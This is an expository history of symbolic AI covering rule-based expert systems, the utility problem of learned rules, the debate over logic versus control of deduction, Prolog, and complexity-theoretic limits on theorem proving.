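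John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON, originally called R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in many combinations of parts. The company used it daily to check orders, add missing components and work out how to fit everything together. XCON worked forward from the order, and its rules usually identified the right next step, so it seldom had to undo anything and its search did not explode.

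The burden fell instead on the people who maintained the rules. XCON grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and Digital's staff had to keep revising them as the company changed its products. A new rule can also conflict with an old one. Suppose one rule puts the disk controller in the first free slot, and someone adds a rule that does the same with a new network card. Each is sensible alone, but if the program applies the new rule first, the controller may end up too far from the disk for its cable to reach. Among 5,000 rules there are about 12.5 million pairs that could conflict. Almost all are harmless, but someone who adds a rule has to find the few that are not.

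### Matching rules to facts

A program like XCON also has to find out, at every step, which of its rules apply. It compares the conditions of the rules with the facts in its working memory, which describe the current state of the problem. A program with 5,000 rules of three conditions each and 1,000 facts would need 15 million comparisons to test every condition against every fact. It would then have to check which facts satisfy all the conditions of a rule together. If it starts afresh at each step, it spends most of its time on matching.

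Charles Forgy's Rete algorithm, published in 1982, avoids most of this repetition. Because a typical step changes only a few facts, Rete stores the facts that match each condition and the combinations that match several conditions of a rule together. When a fact changes, the program updates only the affected matches. If a step adds five facts, the program compares facts with single conditions at most 75,000 times instead of 15 million. It can also test a condition once for all the rules that contain it.

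Rete can use a lot of memory because it stores partial matches. If 200 facts match a rule's first condition, 200 match its second and every pair fits together, Rete stores 40,000 partial matches for that rule alone. If another 200 facts match the third condition in the same way, there are eight million complete matches. With Rete, the program doesn't have to find the same combinations again, but Rete cannot reduce the number of combinations.

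### When a rule costs more than it saves

Because extracting knowledge from experts was slow, researchers in the 1980s tried to make programs learn heuristics from their own experience. In explanation-based learning, a program works out why a choice succeeded or failed and stores the reason as a general rule. For example, if a program puts block D on block C and then has to take D off again to move C, it can derive from this one case the rule "do not stack anything on a block that you still have to move". A program could learn thousands of such rules without an expert.

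A program that stores them all may become slower. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, stated the condition that learned rules have to meet. The total benefit of applying a rule must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. For a single rule, this means:

**search saved × frequency of use > cost of matching**

Here the frequency is the fraction of checks in which the rule applies. Suppose a rule applies once in 50 checks and saves 200 milliseconds of search when it does, for an average saving of 4 milliseconds per check. If a check takes 1 millisecond, the program gains 3 milliseconds per check. If the rule has complicated conditions and a check takes 6 milliseconds, the program loses 2 milliseconds per check. This slowdown from a correct and occasionally very helpful rule is called the utility problem.

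Rules that are worth keeping individually can still be harmful together. Suppose each decision takes 100 milliseconds of search without rules, and each rule takes 1 millisecond to check. A rule that applies to one decision in 20 and removes the whole search saves 5 milliseconds on average, so it easily passes the test. Twenty such rules, each for different decisions, would cover every case and reduce the time to 20 milliseconds. But if the program learns 180 more that cover the same cases in other words, it spends 200 milliseconds checking rules at each decision, twice as long as searching without rules, even though each of the 200 would pass the test on its own. *COMPOSER*, a paper about a later learning system, therefore defines a rule's utility relative to the planner that receives it.

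Minton tested his approach in PRODIGY, a planner that, like STRIPS, uses means–ends analysis. PRODIGY simplified the rules it learned. As it solved further problems, it estimated how much time each rule took to apply and how much it saved, and discarded those that did not save time overall. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, it typically kept only about a fifth of the rules it learned. With these, it solved problems two to three times as fast, nearly as fast as with handwritten rules. Both the simplification and the selection were critical.

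Zito-Wolf also points out that Minton's measurements showed a consistent speed-up but did not clearly show that it grew with the length of the problem. A rule that reduces the number of choices at each step should help more on longer problems, because it reduces *b* in *bⁿ*. The measurements therefore establish that selected rules make a planner faster, but leave open whether such rules slow the explosion.

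The same difficulty affects macros, which are sequences of steps that a program stores and reuses as single steps. Like the Logic Theorist's stored theorems, macros add to the choices at every point. Finkelstein and Markovitch warn in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that this can severely slow a problem solver. Minton's earlier program MORRIS, described in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985), therefore saved only those parts of a plan that it used often or that helped with difficult subproblems.

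A single learned rule can also take far too much computation to use. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied Soar, a system intended to achieve general intelligence. When Soar solves part of a problem, it stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it doesn't have to solve that part again. Tambe and colleagues compared Soar's speed on eight tasks before and after learning. After learning, Soar needed far fewer actions on all eight tasks, but it took longer overall on four of them.

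| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Overall effect on matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times fewer | about 10 times faster |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times fewer | about 5 times faster |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times fewer | slightly slower |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 4 times slower |

On the magic square task, the time per action grew about 25-fold after Soar learned only five chunks. The slowdown came from the work of matching individual chunks. Five more rules were too few to explain it, and Soar was already using a highly optimised version of the Rete matching algorithm.

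A rule about routes shows how this happens. Its conditions are that you are at x, that x connects to z, and that z connects to y. If every place has three connections, there are three partial matches after one road and nine after two. A similar rule for a route of ten roads would have 59,049, so the number again grows as *bⁿ*, this time inside a single rule. Before learning, Soar might have found the route quickly because other heuristics guided its choice of road. But those heuristics don't affect the matching routine, which examines every route of the right length. In the worst case, learning can therefore turn a well-guided search into an exponential one.

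Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history. A programmer who notices a slow hand-written rule can rewrite it, but a system that learns by itself has nobody to do this. Discarding bad rules, as PRODIGY did, reduces the average amount of computation but sets no firm limit on it. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that using a rule learned in this way can still take more computation than solving the original problem again.

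Tambe and colleagues limited what a rule can express, so that the computation needed to match a chunk grows only in proportion to its length. For example, if each place can have only one connection under any given label, a match cannot branch. A programmer must then record roads under separate labels such as "north exit" and "east exit", and a chunk learned from a journey north will not help with a journey east. Limiting rules in this way guarantees that each chunk can be matched quickly, but Soar may need many more chunks to cover the same situations.

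## Was the trouble with logic itself or with how deduction was controlled?

By 1980, many AI researchers had concluded from the slow theorem provers of the 1960s that logic was a poor basis for an intelligent program. Robert Moore of SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) disagreed. He argued in 1982 that the early programs had failed because they controlled deduction badly and because people had chosen the axioms without thinking about how a program would use them.

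### Newell's view of logic

Moore was replying to Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Newell described a belief that "logic is a bad thing for AI", which had persisted after the dispute over uniform proof procedures ended. He only partly agreed, holding that logic is the right tool for working out what a program knows but often a poor choice for the program's own reasoning.

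In Newell's sense, a program knows everything that follows from its sentences, even consequences it could never derive. A program that holds the rules of chess therefore "knows" whether White can force a win. How much of this knowledge it can use depends on how it stores and searches its sentences, which Newell summed up as representation = knowledge + access. He had once told McCarthy in public that logic is for analysing knowledge, not for reasoning with it, and McCarthy "denied it flat out".

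### The block of unknown colour

Moore accepted that logic is the tool for analysis. He used a puzzle to show that programs also need it for reasoning. Blocks A, B and C stand in a row. A is green, C is blue, and B's colour is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that is not green?

At least one green block is next to a block that is not green, although we cannot tell which pair it is. If B is green, it is next to C, which is blue. If B is not green, it is next to A, which is green. A resolution prover reaches the same conclusion by assuming the opposite, that every block next to a green block is green. Since A is green, B must be green, and then C must be green too, which contradicts the fact that C is blue.

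Moore knew of no AI system without an explicit basis in logic that could reason in this way. A program that only lists the colour of each block has no way to record that B is either green or not green. He also gave the example of a doctor who need not decide between two diagnoses because the treatment is the same for both. The expert systems of the time could handle such a case only if their designers had foreseen it and written a special rule, so the designers had done the reasoning by cases themselves.

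This is a good argument that a general reasoner must cope with incomplete information. It is a weaker argument for theorem provers, because Moore counted any formalism that can express "or" and reason by cases as a logic. By that definition, Minsky's frames would become a logic if someone added these abilities, whatever search method the frames used.

### Two causes of the early failures

Moore acknowledged that the search space of resolution generally grows exponentially, or worse, with the number of formulas. But he thought the early programs had made this explosion worse than it needed to be.

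Some early programs used every "if" rule both forward and backward, and so did much of their work twice. Later ones avoided this by using all rules in one direction, usually backward from the goal. The rule about Jewish mothers showed how that can go wrong, and Moore gave another example from arithmetic: if *x* + 1 is less than *y*, then *x* is less than *y*. A program that uses this rule backward to find out whether 9 is less than 7 will check whether 10 is less than 7, then 11, then 12, and never stop. If it uses the rule forward from the fact that 3 is less than 7, it will conclude that 2, 1 and 0 are less than 7, then stop because there are no smaller whole numbers.

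The other cause was the wording of the axioms. People had chosen them to be short and simple, as in a logic textbook. Moore compared three definitions of "above". All of them say that *x* is above *y* if *x* is on *y*, and they differ in how they extend this to a stack:

- **Upward:** *x* is on some *z* that is above *y*.
- **Downward:** some *z* is on *y*, and *x* is above *z*.
- **Middle-out:** *x* is above some *z*, and *z* is above *y*.

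For any finite number of objects, the three definitions give the same answers about which objects are above which. Moore recommended the upward definition for listing everything above a given object, since it can start at the bottom and add one object at a time. The downward definition suits listing everything below an object. He called the middle-out definition hard to control for any purpose.

The reason is the number of proofs each definition allows. In a stack of 11 objects, the upward definition gives one proof that the top object is above the bottom one. The middle-out definition gives 4,862, because it lets a program split the stack at any point and then split each part again. For 21 objects, it gives about 1.8 billion. A program needs only one of these proofs, but it may work through a great many if it is looking for something else or for every answer.

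Newell had mentioned a puzzle in which the choice of description matters even more. Someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries every way of laying the dominoes faces a combinatorial explosion. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one black and one white square, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell added that nobody had found a reasonable way to make a program look for the better description. So Moore's advice to choose axioms carefully leaves much of the thinking to whoever writes them.

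### Algorithm = logic + control

Moore's diagnosis built on work by two former defenders of resolution at Edinburgh. In "Computation and Deduction" (1973), Patrick Hayes argued that running a program is a form of controlled deduction. An interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions, has the same structure as a theorem prover. He proposed that programmers state the logic of a problem in one language and the control in another. He also made what Moore considered the first detailed proposal for a prover that reasons about which deductions to make.

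Hayes's later paper "In Defence of Logic" (1977) was about meaning. He complained that researchers drew diagrams with labels such as "cause" and "impact" and relied on readers to know the English words, though nothing in the system fixed what the labels meant. Logic has an exact account of what would make each sentence true. Newell agreed with much of the paper but thought Hayes was unfair to the diagrams he criticized, which came from Roger Schank's work on language and had a simple model of cause and effect behind them.

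Robert Kowalski (1979) turned the idea of controlled deduction into a slogan in the title of his paper, *Algorithm = Logic + Control*. He defined the logic of an algorithm as the knowledge it uses and the control as the strategy for using that knowledge. Changing the control can make an algorithm faster or slower but should not change its answers.

His clearest example is the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and in which each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that works backward from the 40th number after the initial 1 has to find the 39th and the 38th. To find the 39th, it has to find the 38th again, and this kind of repetition brings the total to about 331 million calls. A program that works forward from the start of the sequence uses the same definition, but it needs only 39 additions and has to store only the last two numbers.

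Better control cannot make every definition efficient, however. We can define a sorted list as a rearrangement of the original list in which the items are in order. A program that follows this literally may generate all 3,628,800 arrangements of ten items and check each one. Checking the order while building each arrangement is more efficient, but Kowalski found no control strategy that made this definition a reasonable sorting method. A different definition, which splits the list into smaller and larger items and sorts each part, is efficient even with very simple control. He concluded that the choice of representation can matter more than the control strategy.

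### How Prolog controls deduction

Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) recall in *The birth of Prolog* that Prolog, the best-known language built on these ideas, came out of their Marseille group's effort to process French. The group had a preliminary version by the end of 1971. Kowalski had been trying to rebuild Winograd's SHRDLU in resolution logic and worked with Alain Colmerauer on this. Prolog Heritage's *1972* describes the result as a resolution prover restricted to Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one conclusion.

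That restriction lets a program read each rule as a procedure: to prove the conclusion, prove the conditions one after another. Here is a small program, in English:

1. The lamp is on the book.
2. The book is on the box.
3. The box is on the table.
4. *x* is above *y* if *x* is on *y*.
5. *x* is above *y* if *x* is on *z* and *z* is above *y*.

Suppose we ask whether the lamp is above the box. Prolog tries the clauses in the order in which they stand:

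- Clause 4 reduces the question to whether the lamp is on the box. No fact says so, and Prolog goes back to try another clause.
- Clause 5 asks for something that the lamp is on and that is above the box. By clause 1, the lamp is on the book.
- Prolog now has to show that the book is above the box. Clause 4 reduces this to whether the book is on the box, which is clause 2. The answer is yes.

Prolog uses depth-first search with backtracking. It follows one line of reasoning as far as it goes and returns to the last untried choice only when that line fails. It never combines clauses unrelated to the goal, so adding a thousand facts about a kitchen would make no difference to a question about something else.

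The result now depends on the order of the conditions and clauses. Suppose we swap the conditions of clause 5, so that it reads "*z* is above *y* and *x* is on *z*". Its meaning is the same, and Prolog still finds that the lamp is above the box. But if we ask whether the box is above the lamp, Prolog first looks for something above the lamp. Clause 4 finds nothing, so Prolog tries clause 5, which again requires something above the lamp, and the search never ends. With the original order, Prolog answers "no" after a few steps. If we also put the altered clause 5 ahead of clause 4, Prolog cannot even establish that the lamp is above the book, although this follows almost directly from clause 1.

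So Prolog is incomplete, meaning it can miss answers that follow from its clauses. The cause is its depth-first search, not its rule of inference. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) notes that the same rule finds every such answer if the program searches breadth-first, advancing all lines of reasoning together. But breadth-first search can need far more memory. With ten choices at each step, it holds ten billion unfinished proofs by step ten, while a depth-first search holds one proof and fewer than a hundred untried choices. Some later versions of Prolog use tabling, which stores goals and their answers so the program need not pursue the same goal again. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), these versions can depart from pure depth-first search in the parts of a program that use tabling.

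Prolog also gives up part of logic. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) points out that a Horn clause cannot state that *a* or *b* has some property without saying which. The facts and rules of a Prolog program also cannot state outright that something is false. Prolog instead uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* defends this for a database that defines a relation completely, as SHRDLU's record of its blocks does.

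Prolog, the most successful descendant of resolution, gained speed by dropping direct support for the kind of reasoning that Moore thought only logic could provide. If we give it the three blocks in Moore's puzzle and ask for a green block next to one that is not green, it cannot prove that B is green, so it treats B as not green and answers "A and B". Such a pair does exist, but it may not be A and B. A programmer can avoid this error by adding the rule that every block next to a green block is green, asking whether C is green, and reading "yes" as a contradiction, but this means the programmer has worked out the logic in advance.

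### Japan's bet on logic programming

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers around logic programming. The planners wanted machines that could use large stores of knowledge to translate, hold conversations and give expert advice. Their target was 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one step of a Prolog program. Ordinary computers of the time could perform perhaps 100,000. The British revival of AI in the same year was partly a response to the Japanese plans.

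The target was impressive, but greater speed alone lets a blind search go only a few steps deeper. The plan therefore depended on programmers writing clauses that kept the search small.

By 1992 the project had spent more than 50 billion yen and built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, an operating system for them, and experimental programs for subjects such as law and genetics. Researchers used one of its theorem provers to settle open questions in algebra. But the machines did not translate or converse as the planners had hoped, and almost no one bought them, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. Prolog Heritage credits the project with making Prolog known around the world.

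The project's main language, KL1, did not have Prolog's automatic backtracking. When several clauses fitted a goal, the program tested a short condition at the start of each, committed to one that passed, and discarded the rest. This made it much easier to divide the work among processors, but a programmer who wanted the machine to search through alternatives had to program the search explicitly. The project failed commercially mainly because of the market for hardware, and it never tested whether logic can cope with a large store of common sense, so its failure is little evidence either way.

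### Reasoning that is not deduction

Better control of deduction helps a program find only those conclusions that follow from its axioms. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), Drew McDermott argued that little of the reasoning that matters is deductive. He had worked on non-monotonic logic himself, and Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the paper, listed him among the holders of the position under attack, along with McCarthy, Hayes and Moore. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott's criticisms of this position, which he described as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking.

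Suppose a car will not start and its lights are dim. A mechanic suspects a flat battery, but a corroded cable would have the same effects. It does not follow from the evidence that the battery is flat, so even a perfectly controlled prover would not derive it. An axiom stating that only a flat battery causes these symptoms would make the deduction valid, but that axiom is false. If all the causes were known, a true axiom could list them. The prover could then deduce that one of them is present, but picking the likeliest would still require something other than deduction.

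Non-monotonic logic was supposed to help with such guesses, but McDermott and Steve Hanks had found a simple story it could not handle. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred with it. We expect Fred to die. In the logic, things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change, and exceptions are kept to a minimum. If Fred dies, he is an exception, because he does not stay alive. But the gun might instead have become unloaded during the wait, in which case the gun is the exception and Fred survives. Each version has one exception, so nothing in the logic favors the one in which Fred dies.

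One repair was to assume that changes happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded during the wait. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, pointed out that if we then learn that Fred survived, the program would conclude that the gun became unloaded in the split second before the shot. Birnbaum thought that people prefer stories in which events have known causes, and that researchers had missed this because they were looking at the formulas rather than the purpose of the guesses. A faster computer or a better search would not have fixed the mistake, because the axioms and default rules permitted it.

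McDermott's argument is compatible with Moore's. Moore had claimed that some common-sense reasoning needs deduction, and the puzzle of the three blocks supports him. Diagnosis supports McDermott's view that deduction is not enough for most such reasoning. His critique does undermine the hope that researchers could produce common sense by writing down what people know as axioms and working out later how to control deduction. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough.

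### Can knowledge be separate from its use?

Birnbaum was replying to "Logic and Artificial Intelligence" (1991) by Nils Nilsson, who had helped design STRIPS. Nilsson defended separating facts from procedures with a point he credited to McCarthy, that a machine can use a stated fact for purposes its designer never foresaw. Birnbaum agreed that this was valuable but denied that it required a description of knowledge completely independent of its use.

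His best evidence came from Green's QA3, whose success had depended critically on how Green worded the axioms. Green had also noticed that QA3 mixed up different kinds of information when it wrote programs. Some axioms described the problem and others described the programming language for the answer, and QA3 produced useless clauses by trying facts about the problem where only facts about the language could help. Green suggested telling the prover when to use each kind.

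Birnbaum also concluded that the categories that help a program find its facts may add nothing to what those facts imply. If the only tools a program has facts about are screwdrivers, hammers and saws, replacing "tool" with "screwdriver, hammer or saw" throughout would not change any of its conclusions about the world. Yet a program that files its facts under "tool" may find the right one much sooner. A theory of knowledge that considers only what facts imply cannot explain why "tool" is a better category than an arbitrary one.

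He recommended drafting the knowledge, writing a program that uses it, and then revising both together. He thought everybody did this in practice. He did not conclude that researchers should stop stating facts, since knowledge can suit many uses without being independent of all of them.

That is close to what Moore and Kowalski had said about choosing axioms. Kowalski also wrote that Hewitt's case for Planner, usually taken as an argument against logic, could equally serve as an argument for Kowalski's own formula. So the defenders of logic conceded much of the original complaint. They no longer claimed that a uniform procedure could solve hard problems from any correct list of axioms. They disputed only the inference that programs should stop using axioms and deduction.

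They still had to show that control can be separated from logic, so that changing it doesn't affect the answers. Databases are their best example. Suppose a company stores 1,000 suppliers, 5,000 products and 100,000 records of who supplies what, and a user asks who supplies pens. A program that starts with the suppliers may have to go through all 100,000 records, while one that starts by looking up "pen" needs only the few records for that product. The database system chooses the order, so the user doesn't have to. But such a query concerns a fixed set of stored records, and the search always ends.

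Prolog is a less convincing example. Programmers control its search through the order of clauses and with an instruction called the cut, which tells Prolog to discard the alternatives it has not yet tried. A badly placed cut can remove correct answers. *Inductive logic programming at 30* therefore concludes that a reader has to follow what a Prolog program does, step by step, to understand it. McCarthy had wanted to spare the users of his advice taker this work.

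McCarthy had hoped to state the control itself as sentences. In a note from his files, *How to control reasoning* (1985), he sketched a prover that makes a deduction only if the step is appropriate at that moment according to a second set of sentences. Ideally, these sentences would allow exactly one step at a time. One of his examples was colouring a map with four colours so that no neighbours match. It can be proved that a country with three or fewer neighbours can wait until last, because its neighbours use at most three colours, and this fact is useful for guiding the search.

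The note does not settle how to write such advice in a form that a prover can use. The prover might also spend more time choosing its steps than it saves, as PRODIGY did with its worst rules. In a draft article, *The Use of Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy admitted that nearly thirty years after he had proposed expressing heuristics as sentences, nobody had yet worked out how to do it. He added that readers were welcome to stake their reputations on the claim that nobody ever would.

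## What does complexity theory prove about deduction?

Minsky, Papert and Lighthill argued from experience with slow provers, but that experience did not show that a better prover was impossible. In the same years, mathematicians were finding out which problems no program could solve in a practical amount of time. The computer scientist Michael Rabin applied their results to theorem proving in his 1974 paper "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence". Part of the objection was proved, but the same limits apply to much more than logic.

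### Questions that no program can settle

Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every first-order question. Turing's argument starts from programs that never stop. Suppose a program H could tell whether any given program will stop when it reads a given text. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran for ever, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

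First-order axioms can describe any program step by step, so that "this program stops" follows from the axioms exactly when the program stops. Anyone with a procedure that could answer every first-order question could therefore build H.

A prover therefore has no general rule for when to stop searching for a proof that does not exist. If we could calculate a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, the prover could search up to that limit and then answer "no". It would then answer correctly in every case, which no procedure can do, so no such limit can be calculated. For any computable function, even one that grows much faster than an exponential, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the function's value for a statement of that length.

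Restricting deduction to a narrower subject can make every statement decidable in principle, but still not in practice. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, give the example of Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. In 1930 Mojżesz Presburger published a procedure that decides whether any such statement is true. Martin Davis programmed the procedure in 1954, and the program's greatest success was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

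In 1974 Michael Fischer and Rabin showed that the difficulty lay in Presburger arithmetic itself. For any procedure that decides it, and for every sufficiently large *n*, some statement of about *n* symbols takes more than 2 to the power 2*ᶜⁿ* steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 50 symbols could take more than 4 billion steps and one of 60 symbols more than 18 billion billion, because every ten extra symbols square the bound. Fischer and Rabin also proved a similar bound for the length of proofs, so for the worst statements even perfect advice about where to look would not help, because the proof would be too long to write down.

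Rabin concluded that provers would fail on rather short sentences "very often, perhaps even almost always". The theorem guarantees a hard sentence at each length but does not establish how common such sentences are, so "almost always" was a guess.

### Checking a proof and finding one

In practice, people want only proofs that are short enough to use. Kurt Gödel asked about these in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. As *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) recounts, Gödel observed that a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of length *n* by trying every candidate of that length, and asked how fast its running time must grow with *n*. Trying every candidate takes exponential time. Gödel thought that if a machine could do this in time proportional to *n* or *n*², it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

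Stephen Cook gave a partial answer in his 1971 paper "The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures". He studied satisfiability, the question of whether the conditions in a propositional formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 300 conditions has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, but a program can check any one of them by reading the formula once.

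Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Cook proved that a program can quickly translate any problem in NP, such as whether a school timetable without clashes exists, into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the problem has a solution. Satisfiability is therefore "NP-complete", so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

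Gödel's question is one of these problems, because a program can quickly check a proof of length *n*. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore quickly find reasonably short first-order proofs. It would also quickly identify propositional theorems, since a statement is a theorem exactly when its denial is not satisfiable.

Cook proved that satisfiability is hard if P and NP are different. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November 2026 that the question of whether they differ was still open, and that most computer scientists believe they do. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-found proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says researchers had considered this a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A proof of P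 ≠ NP may therefore be close, but until there is one, this part of the objection depends on a widely held belief.

### Three pigeons and two holes

Armin Haken's theorem of 1985 needs no unproved assumption, but it concerns only resolution. Haken used the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share. To prove this for three pigeons and two holes, a resolution prover assumes that no pigeons share and looks for a contradiction. If "1A" means that pigeon 1 is in hole A, the assumption takes nine clauses:

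- Every pigeon has a hole: "1A or 1B", "2A or 2B", "3A or 3B".
- No two pigeons share hole A: "not 1A or not 2A", "not 1A or not 3A", "not 2A or not 3A".
- No two pigeons share hole B: "not 1B or not 2B", "not 1B or not 3B", "not 2B or not 3B".

The prover can first show that pigeon 2 is not in hole A:

1. "1A or 1B" and "not 1A or not 2A" give "1B or not 2A".
2. "3A or 3B" and "not 2A or not 3A" give "3B or not 2A".
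3. "1B or not 2A" and "not 1B or not 3B" give "not 2A or not 3B".
4. "3B or not 2A" and "not 2A or not 3B" give "not 2A".

In other words, if pigeon 2 took hole A, the other two would have to share hole B. Four similar steps give "not 2B". Then "2A or 2B" and "not 2A" give "2B", which contradicts "not 2B". The whole proof takes ten steps.

A person would count. Each hole holds at most one pigeon, so two holes hold at most two of the three pigeons. The same argument works, at the same length, for a thousand pigeons and 999 holes.

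The clauses refer only to particular pigeons in particular holes, so resolution cannot express "at most two pigeons". A systematic resolution proof instead goes through the sets of holes one by one, showing for each that a group of pigeons one larger than the set cannot fit in it. Twenty holes form more than a million sets, and forty form more than a trillion. Haken proved that every resolution proof of the principle grows exponentially with the number of holes, so no strategy for choosing which clauses to combine can find a short one. Of all these theorems, Haken's comes closest to supporting Minsky and Papert's complaint that people were refining resolution to no purpose.

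The theorem does not apply to other ways of proving the same thing. Cook showed in 1976 that the proof becomes much shorter if the program may define new conditions. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, the proof moves it to the hole the last pigeon left. The remaining pigeons still don't share holes. The program defines conditions for this smaller arrangement and repeats the process until two pigeons have one hole between them. The number of steps is polynomial, growing roughly as the fourth power of the number of holes. But a program could define endlessly many new conditions, and it needs some reason to try these.

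Most researchers doubt that even a better system could have a short proof of every propositional theorem. As Dean and Naibo explain, the existence of such a system would contradict another widely believed conjecture, that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which a program can quickly check a "no" instead of a "yes".

### Lemmas shorten proofs and widen the search

Lemmas can shorten a proof as much as Cook's new conditions do. For example, a program might be given a long row of dominoes and the rule that if any domino falls, the next one falls. To prove that pushing the first domino brings down the one 1,048,576 places further on, the program can apply the rule 1,048,576 times. Alternatively, it can apply the rule twice to prove a lemma that if any domino falls, so does the one two places on. Using that lemma twice proves a lemma about four places, and using the new one twice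 proves a lemma about eight. The twentieth lemma covers the whole distance, so the program needs about 40 steps instead of a million.

In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in first-order logic. He called the step that uses a lemma a "cut" and showed how to remove every cut from a proof. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that, in the worst case, removing the cuts makes the proof's length grow like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The next number has 19,729 digits. George Boolos's "Don't Eliminate Cut" (1984) gives an example of an inference with a proof that a person can write out, although any proof by a standard cut-free method would be far too long for anyone to write.

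Researchers nevertheless had a good reason to leave cuts out of early provers. Wang's 1958 program used a cut-free version of Gentzen's rules, so it only had to consider pieces of the statement it was trying to prove. A lemma can be any statement, so a program that can use cuts has infinitely many possible next steps. Even a fixed store of lemmas adds choices at every step, as the Logic Theorist's did.

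Suppose a proof takes 40 steps with two choices at each, which makes about a trillion possible sequences. Suppose stored lemmas cut the proof to eight steps but add choices at each one. With 20 choices per step, there are about 26 billion sequences, so the lemmas make the search about 40 times smaller. With 32 choices, the search is the same size as it was without the lemmas. With 40, there are 6.6 trillion sequences, and the program would do better without the lemmas.

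Minsky and Papert described this problem in 1971, in which provers fail when they have too little knowledge and also when they have too much. The complaints about search and storage are therefore about the same difficulty.

### Who the limits apply to

Apart from Haken's theorem and the results on cuts, these results hold however a program reasons. If a problem is undecidable, no program can always answer it correctly, including one that uses frames, procedures or heuristic knowledge. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, point out that storing knowledge in English would not help. Any language that can express as much as first-order logic has the same problem, as long as the program must work out exactly what its knowledge implies.

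A heuristic program can be fast only if it is sometimes wrong, sometimes fails to answer, or accepts only some kinds of question. DENDRAL, for example, was quick on the families of molecules for which it had rules. A theorem prover can be limited in the same ways, for instance by stopping after a minute. This weakens the complexity theorems as an argument for heuristic knowledge over logic.

The theorems also concern the worst case, and many large classes of problems are easy. If every clause in a propositional formula is a Horn clause, the restricted form that Prolog uses, a program can decide satisfiability in time proportional to the formula's length. For unrestricted formulas, modern solvers that learn new clauses from failed attempts often succeed even on very large examples.

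How much the worst case matters depends on how a prover is used. Levesque and Brachman pointed out that a mathematician working on an open problem may be content to let a prover run for months and then redirect it, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it goes out cannot wait and has nobody to redirect its prover. The robot might do well on average, but they noted that nobody seemed able to define an average question. A time limit would guarantee the robot an answer, but its designers could no longer specify what that answer would be, because it would depend on the details of one prover.

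### Saying less to reason faster

Levesque and Brachman preferred to restrict the language. Like Moore, they thought first-order logic was powerful because it lets people leave details out, such as which of two men is Sue's parent. An ordinary database cannot leave such details out, so a program can answer many questions from it by looking things up and counting.

In their example, a database lists two computer science courses, 248 and 373, so a program can find the number of courses by counting the entries. Suppose we also know that course 148 or course 149, or both, are computer science courses, and that 373 is the department's only odd-numbered course. Then 149 can't be a computer science course, so 148 must be, which makes three in all. Counting entries is no longer enough, and the program has to reason by elimination.

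A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman studied a simple frame language for descriptions such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor". The task is to decide whether one description is a special case of another. In the smaller version of the language, a program can compare the descriptions part by part, in time that grows as the square of their length. The larger version adds one operator, which restricts a relation, as in "every *male* friend", and this makes the task at least as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is a theorem.

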